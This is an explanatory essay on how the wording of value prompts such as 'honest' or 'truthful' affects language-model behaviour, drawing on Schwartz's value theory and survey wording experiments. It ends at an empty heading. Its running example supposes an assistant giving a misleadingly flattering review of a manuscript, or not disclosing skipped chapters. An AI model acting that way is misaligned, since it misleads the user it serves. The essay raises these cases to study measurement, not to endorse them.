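# Value-describing prompts for language models: sensitivity to wording and the concept they invoke

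## Prompts that describe a value, and how their effects are observed

A value prompt is text that names or describes a value for a language model to act on, such as honesty, fairness or security. Developers write them to shape the assistants they release. Researchers write them to simulate people with different priorities or to study how models handle values. Both groups must choose how to word the value, and there are usually several options in English.

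Two copies of the same assistant could have developer instructions that differ in one word, with one saying "You are honest" and the other "You are truthful". A user gives each copy the opening chapters of a friend's novel, says the friend hopes to send it to agents next week, and asks for comments to pass on. The chapters are weak, though the dialogue is decent. One assistant might begin by saying the book isn't ready. The other might praise the dialogue and leave out the plot, so that every sentence is accurate but the friend still gets the wrong idea. The two replies might also be indistinguishable.

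This case raises two questions: how much the behaviour changes when the word changes, and which concept each word invokes. That concept could be candour, accuracy, bluntness, or something vaguer like being a good assistant. Answering one question does not answer the other. If the replies differ, the reason might be that honesty and truthfulness are slightly different things, or that one of the words happens to bring a harsher tone. If the replies match, the model might treat the words as one concept, or training might already have fixed how it talks about manuscripts, so that neither word had any effect.

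### System prompts and repeated runs

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation. Users normally don't see it, but the model processes it together with whatever they type. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) put system text first, then the turns of the dialogue, then a command in the user's final turn. They stated in the system text only that the responses are based on a specific value, and named the value in the final command. A value prompt therefore doesn't have to be in the system prompt, though it usually is.

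The same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, describe each step as a conditional probability:

P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ)

x_t is the next token, x_<t is everything before it (the system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far), and θ is the model's parameters. The function f gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, often at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "weak" has a probability of 0.30 after the words "This opening is", and "promising" has 0.25, some runs will choose "weak" and others "promising", and the chosen word becomes part of the context for the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how random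 the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which in principle makes the reply repeatable.

Differences between answers to the same prompt are sampling noise, and a single reply from each assistant is not enough to separate that noise from the effect of the word. Repeating the prompts can help, and *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) ran each one 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Abbo and Belpaeme instead set the temperature to zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. If two tokens are nearly tied, a changed word can then alter the rest of the reply by shifting the probabilities only slightly, while a large shift goes unseen if the most probable token stays the same.

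### The forms a value prompt takes

Value prompts come in five main forms. The examples below apply each to honesty.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Single adjective | You are honest. |
| Value name | Give replies that align with the value of honesty. |
| Name with a definition | You value honesty. Honesty means stating what you believe and leaving no false impressions. |
| List of behaviours | Point out the most serious fault. Admit when you are unsure. Correct a false impression even if nobody asks. |
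| Persona | You are a person who cares about honesty above almost everything else. |

Prompts that describe a value differ mainly in how much interpretation they leave to the model. If a prompt gives only an adjective or the value's name, the interpretation comes entirely from the model's training. Abbo and Belpaeme, for example, request a short response that aligns with a value and give only the value's name. A definition narrows the interpretation but adds more words, each with its own associations.

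A prompt can list behaviours without naming the value they express. The nearest published example is the "Value Anchor" prompt in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024). It instructs the model to answer "as a person that is", followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws", which stands for one kind of conformity. The phrase describes conduct, but the words before it also make the prompt a persona, and real prompts often mix forms in this way.

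Yehudai and colleagues combine a persona with a definition. Their prompt for power begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a sentence on what that involves: status, prestige, and control over people and resources. They wrote ten such prompts from published definitions of ten values, and also tried a variant that only names the value. Honesty is not one of the ten, but the benevolence prompt lists "honest" alongside helpful, forgiving, loyal and responsible, so it also prompts for honesty to a small degree.

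### Schwartz's ten values

Those definitions come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values underlies much of the research on value prompts. Schwartz (2022) describes a value as a desirable goal that motivates action across many situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. People also rank their values, and since most actions serve some values at the expense of others, the ranking matters more than the importance of any single value.

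The theory has ten values in four broader groups.

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence |
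| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
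| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism and self-direction, at opposite ends of the table, are also neighbours. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, uses power as an example. Achievement is next to power because one action can often bring both success and dominance. Universalism is opposite power because an act that seeks dominance can rarely also protect everyone's welfare. Schwartz points out that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times.

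The boundaries between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats the circle as a continuum, so researchers can divide it into as many values as their work requires. A refined version of the theory has nineteen. The continuum also implies a pattern in how other variables relate to the values. For example, if religiosity correlates most strongly with tradition, its correlation with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, reaching its lowest point at hedonism.

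The theory appeals to researchers studying value prompts because it supplies definitions to paste into a prompt and predicts which other values should change, and in which direction, when the prompt works. However, it was developed to describe human motives and may not fit a language model.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz also developed the usual questionnaire for measuring values, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of a person and rate how much that person is like them, rather than rating abstract words such as "equality". One item for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time". The assumption is that people can recognise their values in someone else even if they have never put them into words.

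Three versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) recur in the literature: a 40-item version, a 21-item version for the European Social Survey, and a revised 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, which covers all nineteen narrower values. In studies of models, answers typically run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The European Social Survey numbers its answers in the opposite order, and GESIS recommends reversing them before scoring.

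A value's raw score is the average over its items. Some respondents tick high numbers for everything, so researchers usually subtract the respondent's average across the whole questionnaire:

centred score = mean of the value's items − mean of all items

Someone who averages 4 on the power items and 5 overall has a centred score of −1 for power, so power counts as a low priority despite the fairly high raw score.

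To give a model the PVQ, researchers paste its items into a prompt, usually with an instruction to reply only in numbers. If a value prompt comes first, the model could score high by matching vocabulary. For example, Yehudai and colleagues' prompt for stimulation mentions excitement and daring adventures, and one of the stimulation items in the 21-item version describes somebody who looks for adventures and wants an exciting life. Rozen and colleagues took the phrases for their Value Anchor from a different questionnaire, which avoids reusing the items directly, but the prompt and the test still concern the same values.

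### Statements, choices and conduct

A model that rates honesty as very important may still flatter the friend, so it matters whether a researcher has recorded what the model states about its values, what it chooses in a scenario, or what it does during a longer task.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures choices rather than the statements that the PVQ yields. Its scenarios come from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users sought advice. Two language models wrote possible actions for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options, each representing a different value. In one post, a parent learns that an ex-partner is taking their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle, despite an agreement to discuss such introductions first. The parent could insist on a say in future plans, propose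 a meeting to revisit the agreement, concentrate on the fun the boy will have, or remind the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Even in this format, the wording can give away the matching option, since a model instructed to value tradition would see the word "traditions" in the last one.

A choice can also take the form of a free reply, as with the comments on the manuscript. Ye and colleagues class such replies as open-ended conversations, which they place between structured tests with fixed answers and agentic simulations, where the model plays a part in a situation and makes decisions as it unfolds. The simulations come closest to the longer task of editing the whole novel, returning the file and summarizing the changes. If the assistant skipped two chapters, neither a questionnaire item nor a single reply about the opening chapters would show whether it disclosed this in its summary.

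Fixed answers are easy to score, but free text needs a judge, which is often another language model with its own prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) had a model label replies on a five-step scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly aligning with it. They gave the judge the value's name and definition, and instructed it to look at intent and behaviour and to give no credit merely for phrases like "I value". The wording of the value is therefore part of both the prompt under study and the measurement in such an experiment.

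In all three cases, the evidence is the model's output. Ye and colleagues use "construct", a psychologist's term for an attribute such as honesty, to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses. They do not claim that experiences underlie this pattern.

### Value wording, frame wording and the wording of the situation

"Rewording the prompt" can mean changing any of three things. The value wording names or describes the value itself, and replacing "honest" with "truthful" changes only this. The frame wording surrounds the value, so "You are honest" might become "Answer as an honest person would". The situation wording is the text the model must respond to. For example, the user could submit the manuscript as their own work, or mention that the friend will read the reply, while the system prompt stays the same.

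In one experiment, Huang and colleagues changed the framing of the prompt but kept the value and the scenarios the same. The model had to either choose the option that best fits a named value or impersonate someone who strongly endorses that value and answer accordingly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead describes a design that varies the situation, placing each questionnaire item in 625 backgrounds built from every combination of four contextual features with five settings each.

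A questionnaire's instructions are also part of the situation the model responds to. In one version of the PVQ instructions, Huang and colleagues tell the model to compare each statement with its "personality". In another, they refer to its reasoning patterns and decision-making tendencies, and replace "like me" in the answer scale with "aligned with my approach".

Some changes are hard to classify. Changing "You are honest" to "You value honesty" replaces an adjective with a noun, which grammatically requires a new frame. The first sentence ascribes a trait and the second a priority, and a person can have either without the other. "Greatly" in "greatly values power" is also hard to classify, because it is part of the frame but sets how strongly the value should count.

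Han and colleagues' system prompts vary both the template and the description of the value. The five templates include a short profile, a role-play with an importance score of 6 out of 6, and a mock survey question already answered "strongly agree". For each template, a language model wrote 100 variations on the value's definition, which makes 500 prompts per value. The researchers drew one of the 500 at random for each query. This suits their aim of averaging over many phrasings, but a difference between two replies could come from the template, the definition or both.

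## What survey experiments show about changing one word

Pollsters dealt with near-synonyms long before prompt writers did. To find out whether a result reflects public opinion or the wording of the question, they usually run a split-ballot experiment. They divide respondents at random, give each half a version of the question that differs in one expression, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

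The experiment can't show which wording is better. In their review of the field, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out that it tests whether two questions give consistent answers, not whether either is valid. A researcher could check a reported wage against payroll records, but no such record exists for an opinion.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1941 Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. 62% said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% said yes to forbidding them, even though the two answers seem to mean the same thing. Rugg's explanation, quoted in the Macmillan textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

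Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated Rugg's experiment with about 6,300 people in 36 samples from several countries. They report a significant effect in 35 of the samples and an overall Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations) of 1.96, compared with 0.65 for Rugg's study. The increase is hard to believe, because their test statistic implies that the two groups' answers differed by at least 65 percentage points, compared with 16 in Rugg's study. They could have got such a large difference by comparing "yes" with "yes" instead of "no, don't allow" with "yes, forbid". Anyone who tolerates the speeches will say yes to allowing them and no to forbidding them, whatever the effect of the wording. The article gives effect sizes rather than percentages, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason not to rely on the 1.96.

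*Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which covers four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" to people who don't care much either way. Suppose that 46 people in 100 want the speeches banned, 38 want them permitted and 16 are indifferent. The indifferent people say no to "forbid" because they don't want a ban, and no to "allow" because they don't want to endorse the speeches either. So 46 people say yes to "forbid" and 62 say no to "allow", which matches Rugg's percentages even though nobody's opinion depends on the wording.

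On this account, both questions measure the same attitude, but people express it differently. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested this by examining how answers to the two kinds of question correlate in two experiments, one on environmental issues and the other on ethnic groups. The correlations were consistent with a single underlying attitude.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) then used ten experiments to examine what the answers mean to people. The leading hypothesis, that people with moderate views avoid both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" because they sound extreme, explained only part of the wording effect. Answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so they measure the attitude less uniformly. The article still concludes that the two questions are equally valid.

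In this case, the percentages differ by 16 points even though the concept stays the same. If "honest" and "truthful" in a value prompt produced different questionnaire scores, the model could likewise be treating them as one value and using the answer scale differently for each word.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes questions on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. One item was "welfare". In 1984, 1985 and 1986, some randomly chosen respondents got "assistance to the poor" instead.

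Rasinski (1989), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed all three years. In 1985, 65% said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, while 20% said so about welfare. The gap was about 40 points in each of the other two years. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, had already found an average gap of 39 points in surveys by several organisations going back to 1968. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), which used data from 1986 to 2010, found that the effect was widespread, remaining significant in subgroups as small as a fifth of the sample.

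Rasinski found that wording can affect more educated people more strongly, although many researchers had expected it to influence mainly people with little education or no firm views. In 1984, 18% of college-educated respondents wanted more spending on "assistance to big cities", but 51% wanted more on "solving the problems of the big cities". Among people who hadn't finished high school, the figures were 30% and 49%. Rasinski suggests that more educated people may be better at noticing fine distinctions between the phrases.

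Not every change of label had an effect. Five of the issues in Rasinski's analysis had substantially different labels. Three of them, including welfare, showed consistent differences across the three years, but foreign aid and defence did not.

#### Smith's evidence on waste and bureaucracy

Smith tested two explanations for the dislike of "welfare". One was that Americans associate the word with racial minorities. If so, answers about welfare should be more closely related to racial attitudes than answers about the poor are. Smith measured how closely each was associated with answers to 20 questions on race, using gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. The average gammas were almost identical: 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for the poor in 1984, and 0.254 and 0.246 in 1985. This counts against the racial explanation but doesn't quite rule it out, because the correlations would stay the same if racial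 associations lowered everyone's support for welfare by a similar amount.

The other explanation was that people think of waste and bureaucracy when they hear "welfare". The survey had no questions about government waste, so Smith looked for indirect signs. People who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare, but were slightly more likely to support spending on the poor. Some questions about alienation, such as whether public officials care about ordinary people, showed a similar contrast. Smith interprets this to mean that some alienated people regard welfare as waste rather than as a possible benefit to themselves.

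"Assistance to the poor" also had stronger links to questions about redistribution and the government's duty to help. Smith therefore considered it a better measure of support for the welfare state than "welfare," which also measures a second concern. The evidence for that second concern is suggestive at best. The association between welfare and taxes almost disappeared in 1985, but Smith treated that result as an outlier because four of six surveys had shown the association.

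A dictionary wouldn't have revealed the problem. Smith checked nine, and none mentioned that "welfare" had negative connotations.

### The same programmes or different ones

Smith's explanation assumes that both phrases refer to much the same thing but "welfare" has worse associations. *Hate Welfare But Help the Poor* develops a version of this idea in three studies of stereotypes. People hold welfare recipients more responsible for their poverty than they hold poor people in general, so they may be less generous when asked about "welfare" because they picture a different recipient.

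But the two phrases may not refer to the same thing. The same person might think of monthly cash payments on hearing "welfare" and of food banks and shelters on hearing "assistance to the poor". Preferring shelters to cash payments would then be a consistent opinion about two policies. Researchers call the assumption that both phrases cover the same programmes "programmatic equivalence". *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) makes this assumption openly, describing "welfare" as another label for public assistance to the poor.

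The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris tested the assumption in 2013 by examining which government programmes people associate with each phrase. They found that people associate the phrases with different programmes. *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances* (Doherty, Garbarski and Guzman Rivera, 2023) describes the gap in support as apparently rooted in this difference. If so, the most famous example of a wording effect partly compares answers to two different questions.

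Both explanations could still be true. When asked what "welfare" covers, people who dislike it may list the programmes they dislike, so their bad associations would shape the list. A stricter test would describe the same programme to everyone, such as a food benefit, and call it "welfare" for only half of them. Any remaining gap in support would have to come from the word's associations. Smith's figures weakly support the other explanation, since support for food stamps was as low as support for welfare, even though "food stamps" names a particular form of help and avoids the disliked word.

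The effect also depends on what people are asked to judge. Scholars Strategy Network's *What Americans Think about Poverty and How to Reduce It* notes that the gap is especially large for questions about spending. When YouGov randomly used "government welfare" or "government assistance" in questions about recipients and how well the programmes work, it found no significant difference. "Government assistance" doesn't mention the poor, so part of the usual gap may come from adding "the poor" rather than removing "welfare".

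Doherty and colleagues surveyed 1,444 people in the Chicago area about policies limiting police involvement in immigration enforcement. Some respondents read that the purpose was to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, some read that it was to show a commitment to inclusivity, and some read no reason. Support was practically the same in all three groups, although the sample was large enough to detect an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed only the stated reason for the policies, so it resembles a change in frame wording more than a change from "welfare" to "the poor". Doherty and colleagues warn that journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can make small wording changes seem to matter more than they usually do.

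### Where a word can affect an answer

Rasinski divides answering a survey question into four stages: interpretation, retrieval, judgement and reporting. A single word can affect the answer at any stage.

At the interpretation stage, respondents work out what the question is about. Kalton and Schuman describe research on television viewing in which people often took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday. If people think of different programmes when they hear "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", the difference in their answers arises at this stage.

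Respondents then retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory. Rasinski suggests that "law enforcement" makes people think of the police, including traffic tickets and corruption, while "halting the rising crime rate" makes them think of a safer society. In 1984, 57% wanted more spending on "law enforcement" and 69% on "halting the rising crime rate". Smith's explanation of the welfare gap is also about retrieval, because it supposes that people who understand both phrases the same way remember different things about them.

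Judgement is the step where people weigh the considerations they have remembered. A word can change which consideration matters most, even if the same ones come to mind. Rugg's explanation of the "forbid" result fits this step. People may know under either wording that a ban restricts free speech, but give this more weight when the question contains "forbid".

Finally, respondents have to fit their opinion to the available answers. Most of the forbid/allow gap arises at this stage, according to research on indifferent people and on the meanings of "yes" and "no".

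A split ballot records only final answers, so it can't show which stage of answering the wording affected. Rasinski acknowledges having only indirect evidence that wording changes what people think about, and proposes asking respondents about their thoughts after they answer.

### What survey researchers do about it

A short definition inside the question can clarify an ambiguous word, but only if people use it. Kalton and Schuman cite a check on the 1966 Sample Census of England and Wales, which found that one householder in six gave the wrong number of rooms. The form defined a room in detail, but householders already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the official one.

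Explaining a word may also fail to remove its associations. Smith's collection includes two Gallup surveys that used the phrase "welfare program to help low-income families". In these, 29% and 25% wanted to increase the program, about the same support as for plain "welfare" in other surveys. Respondents weren't randomly assigned to the phrase or the word alone, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that mentioning the purpose raised support much.

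Cognitive interviews can reveal misunderstandings that a split ballot cannot. An interviewer asks people to think aloud while they answer, or to explain afterwards how they understood the question. In the research on television viewing, one question asked what proportion of their evening viewing people spent on news. Only one of 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion, but the others could still have given plausible answers. Because people can't always report what influenced them, interviews are better at detecting a misunderstood word than a weak association.

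Researchers also use several questions for each construct. Kalton and Schuman argue that no single item can capture an abstract attitude, so each item should overlap with it in a different way. Smith adds the practical reason that a politician who saw only the welfare question might conclude that cuts would be popular, while one who saw only the question about the poor might think the public wanted existing programmes to grow. Deciding whether a set of items measures one thing requires the theory of construct validity, which is covered later.

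Another common approach is to ignore the overall percentages and compare groups, assuming that a wording shifts everybody equally. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption often reasonable but not always safe, and Rasinski's results contain an exception. In 1985, 22% of women and 18% of men wanted more spending on "welfare", but 64% of women and 67% of men wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor". A researcher studying whether women are more supportive than men of helping the poor would therefore get a different answer depending on the phrase.

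### How far the comparison with models holds

The split-ballot method applies to language models with little change. A researcher can run the same model with "honest" in the prompt and then with "truthful", keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference beyond sampling noise to the word. This is easier than testing both wordings on the same person, who may remember the first question when answering the second, because a model carries no memory from one separate run to the next.

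But repeated runs of a model differ only by sampling noise, while survey respondents have different opinions. The forbid/allow explanation depends on some respondents being indifferent. Researchers can assign each run a persona, but the simulated respondents still tend to be too similar. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that they agreed with one another more than people do, although their average answers put 22 survey questions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

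In tests, language models have mostly failed to reproduce the wording effects found in people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early comparison, tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, running each version 50 times. In forty pairs, the original question used "allow" and the other version used "forbid". The researchers subtracted how often a model said yes to "forbid" from how often it said no to "allow", so a positive result would match the human pattern. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo had a significant positive result. Three Llama 2 base models, which had not been trained as assistants, had large negative results, and the other five models showed no significant difference.

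These results may be weak evidence of how the models interpreted "forbid". "Yes" was option A in the published sample pairs, so a model that simply preferred option A would strongly reverse the human effect, and a model that preferred "no" would match the human effect only because of that preference. Some of the pairs also changed much more than one word. One original question asked whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, while its counterpart asked whether voting is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". In another pair, the original was about advertisers using facial recognition, and the new version was about employers using it to track attendance. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the models' answers.

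As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues also scrambled letters or added typos, which earlier research suggested would not alter people's answers. On the allow/forbid questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shifted by an average of 25.3 when the wording changed to "forbid" and by 23.2, in the opposite direction, under one kind of scrambling. Its seemingly human response to the word was therefore barely larger than its response to scrambled letters. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were trained using human ratings, generally reacted less than the base models to the survey changes and more to the typos.

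All nine models are now old, but later studies have found other ways that models differ from people. People tend to agree with statements whatever their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same, using more than 37,975 question variations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises Braun's result for English as a bias towards "no". The 2026 paper's own tests found that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others "no", so models are unlikely to share a single human-like tendency.

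Position can matter even more than wording. According to *QSTN* (2025), all nine models in an earlier experiment favoured an answer more when it came last instead of first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the same answer over 20 times more often when it came last. People reading a list, if anything, slightly prefer the first option. Larger models were more stable when the researchers altered the questions, so a small model's sensitivity is a poor guide to a large one's.

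Models can nevertheless be good at predicting what people will do. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that simulations have forecast the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. A model could have learned the welfare result in training, since it appears in textbooks and decades of articles. But a model that can report that Americans prefer "assistance to the poor" to "welfare" won't necessarily change its own answers when the phrase changes. If its answers do change, the model might be reproducing a famous finding rather than drawing on different associations.

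Survey respondents also have a different task from models. They answer questions about something they already have opinions on, while a model given a value prompt receives an instruction. The survey results for "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" show that phrases that seem interchangeable may differ in what they refer to or in their associations. But the size and even the direction of a wording effect in people may not carry over to a model, so researchers need to measure how the model itself acts on "honest" or "truthful".

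## When two wordings name the same value, and what follows if behaviour differs

English has very few absolute synonyms, words that can replace each other in any context without changing the truth of a sentence or its effect on the listener. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, find them mostly among dialect words and technical terms, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". They cite the linguist Eve Clark's principle that any two forms contrast in meaning. If two words did mean exactly the same thing, one would fall out of use or pick up a new shade of meaning.

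Most words in a thesaurus entry are near-synonyms, which can often replace each other but differ in when they apply, what they suggest or how strong they are. "Lie", "untruth" and "fib" all mean a false statement. But a lie is an attempt to deceive, whereas somebody can tell an untruth out of ignorance. A fib is a trivial lie, and the word sounds childish.

Whether two words mean the same depends on how finely we describe their meanings. At a coarse enough level every noun means "thing", and at a fine enough level even "violin" and "fiddle" differ. Edmonds and Hirst therefore treat near-synonyms as sharing a core meaning but differing in peripheral ideas. For example, "error" and "blunder" both describe a person departing from the proper course, but "blunder" adds stupidity and more blame. On this account, it is more useful to ask whether "honest" and "truthful" differ in any way that could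 affect the reply to a value prompt than whether they mean the same in general.

Paraphrases are to phrases and sentences what synonyms are to words, and linguists usually accept an approximate match for both. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, list 25 kinds of change that roughly preserve meaning. They count "their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases, and even "Google must buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube". This standard helps a computer match news reports of the same event, but it is too loose for instructions, where replacing "must" with "might" changes what the reader has to do.

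### Four substitution tests

Edmonds and Hirst's classification of the ways near-synonyms differ suggests four tests for a pair of words.

| Test | Question | A pair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Do the words apply to exactly the same things? | lie / untruth |
| Strength | Do they express the same degree? | ruin / annihilate |
| Evaluation | Do they convey the same approval or disapproval? | slim / skinny |
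| Typical contexts | Do they combine with the same words? | task / job (people face a daunting task, but not a daunting job) |

Two value words prescribe different conduct if they cover different cases, but not if they differ only in the approval or disapproval they express or in the contexts where they are typically used. Even then, the choice of word may change how the reader pictures that conduct.

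### Honest, truthful and sincere

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty differs from both truthfulness and sincerity. They take truthfulness to mean saying only what corresponds to the facts, and sincerity to mean openly expressing a psychological state. In their view, an act is honest when it gives other people good reason to trust the agent to cooperate with them.

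The first is an honest mistake. If a weather assistant reports no wind during a gale because its wind gauge has jammed at zero, and nothing has indicated the fault, the report is honest and sincere but false. AI researchers often make the same distinction between honesty and accuracy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. The distinction is hard to apply when nobody can tell what a model believes, and honesty then has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

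A reply can be truthful but dishonest if it misleads. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example in which John asks his new girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Comments on a manuscript that praise the dialogue and leave out the plot are much like her reply. It is less clear whether such replies are sincere. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which St Athanasius told pursuers looking for Athanasius that he was "not far away". They consider him sincere because he said what he believed.

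The third case is a promise kept reluctantly. Someone who helps a friend move house while wishing they had never agreed to it has acted honestly, on this account, because the friend was right to rely on them. The helper is only pretending to be cheerful, so they aren't being sincere, and truthfulness is barely relevant. This case is the weakest of the three, since many English speakers would call the helper reliable rather than honest.

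| Case | Honest | Truthful | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Promise kept reluctantly | Yes | Doesn't apply | No |

Some of these verdicts depend on the definitions. In everyday English, a truthful witness can be mistaken, so an honest mistake may not separate "truthful" from "honest", though a true but misleading statement still does.

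"Honest" can also mean more than one thing. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022), a study of tweets by American politicians, distinguishes speaking one's beliefs from seeking the truth. Words like "opinion" and "feel" signal the first, and words like "evidence" and "proof" signal the second. A model told to be honest could therefore offer a frank opinion of the manuscript or check the novel's historical details. "Sincere" seems closer to speaking one's beliefs, and "truthful" to seeking the truth.

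"Honest", "truthful" and "sincere" all express approval, so they pass the test of evaluation, but people typically use them in different contexts. They ask for honest feedback, give truthful testimony and offer sincere condolences. "Brutally honest" is a stock phrase, while "brutally sincere" sounds odd. A model that has learned these patterns might be blunter about the manuscript when the prompt contains "honest", even if it would follow the same rules about false statements whichever word was used.

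Honesty also comes in degrees. In another of Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' examples, Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy so badly that she notices only the good parts of his music and comes to believe it is great. She knows she has this tendency, and Jeremy will use her opinion to decide whether to approach a producer. Her praise would be sincere but not fully honest, because he wouldn't rely on it if he knew how she had formed it. An assistant told to be sincere could praise the friend's novel on the same basis, but one told to be honest would have reason to look for faults first or to warn that its praise might be unreliable.

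### Generous, fair and prosocial

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum such as $100 with a stranger, who must accept whatever they get. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that researchers have used the game to study fairness, altruism and self-interest, so the amount given can serve as evidence about several constructs.

Giving $50 of $100 to a stranger is the obvious fair choice, and people with a strong sense of fair play tend to make it, according to *Interpolative Decoding* (2025). It may also be generous, since the giver owes the stranger nothing. Giving $80 is more generous but is not an equal split. Giving $30 isn't equal either, but it is prosocial, meaning it benefits someone else. It is also slightly more than people usually give. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 28%.

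Fairness and generosity differ further if the $100 was earned, because fairness depends on what each person has a claim to, and generosity means giving more than that. If the stranger did four-fifths of the work, $80 is their fair share, and handing it over isn't generous. If the divider did all the work, fairness may require giving nothing, and even $20 is generous.

"Prosocial" covers both kinds of giving. It is also a psychology term that rarely appears in ordinary praise, so it might make a model reply like a research participant or a textbook. A researcher who swaps "generous" for "prosocial" therefore changes the cases covered, the strength and the typical contexts at once.

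### The argument from wording sensitivity

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, ask whether a model's response depends on what a prompt means or merely on its sequence of tokens. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" have the same answer. If a model spreads its answers differently over the two versions, Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that it has overfitted to particular strings of words. The same reasoning gives an argument about value prompts:

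1. Two prompts mean the same.
2. They change behaviour by different amounts, beyond sampling noise.
3. A prompt that works through the concept it names has the same effect in any wording.
4. Therefore, at least one of the prompts doesn't work through that concept alone.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. Suppose an assistant mentions the weak plot in 40% of replies with no value prompt, 60% when told to be truthful and 70% when told to be honest. If the premises hold, something besides the named concept contributed to at least one of the increases. The argument doesn't show which one, and both prompts might still work mainly through the concept of honesty. It also doesn't show that this concept caused the 20-point increase common to both prompts, since both words could make the assistant more critical in general.

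### Do the two prompts really mean the same?

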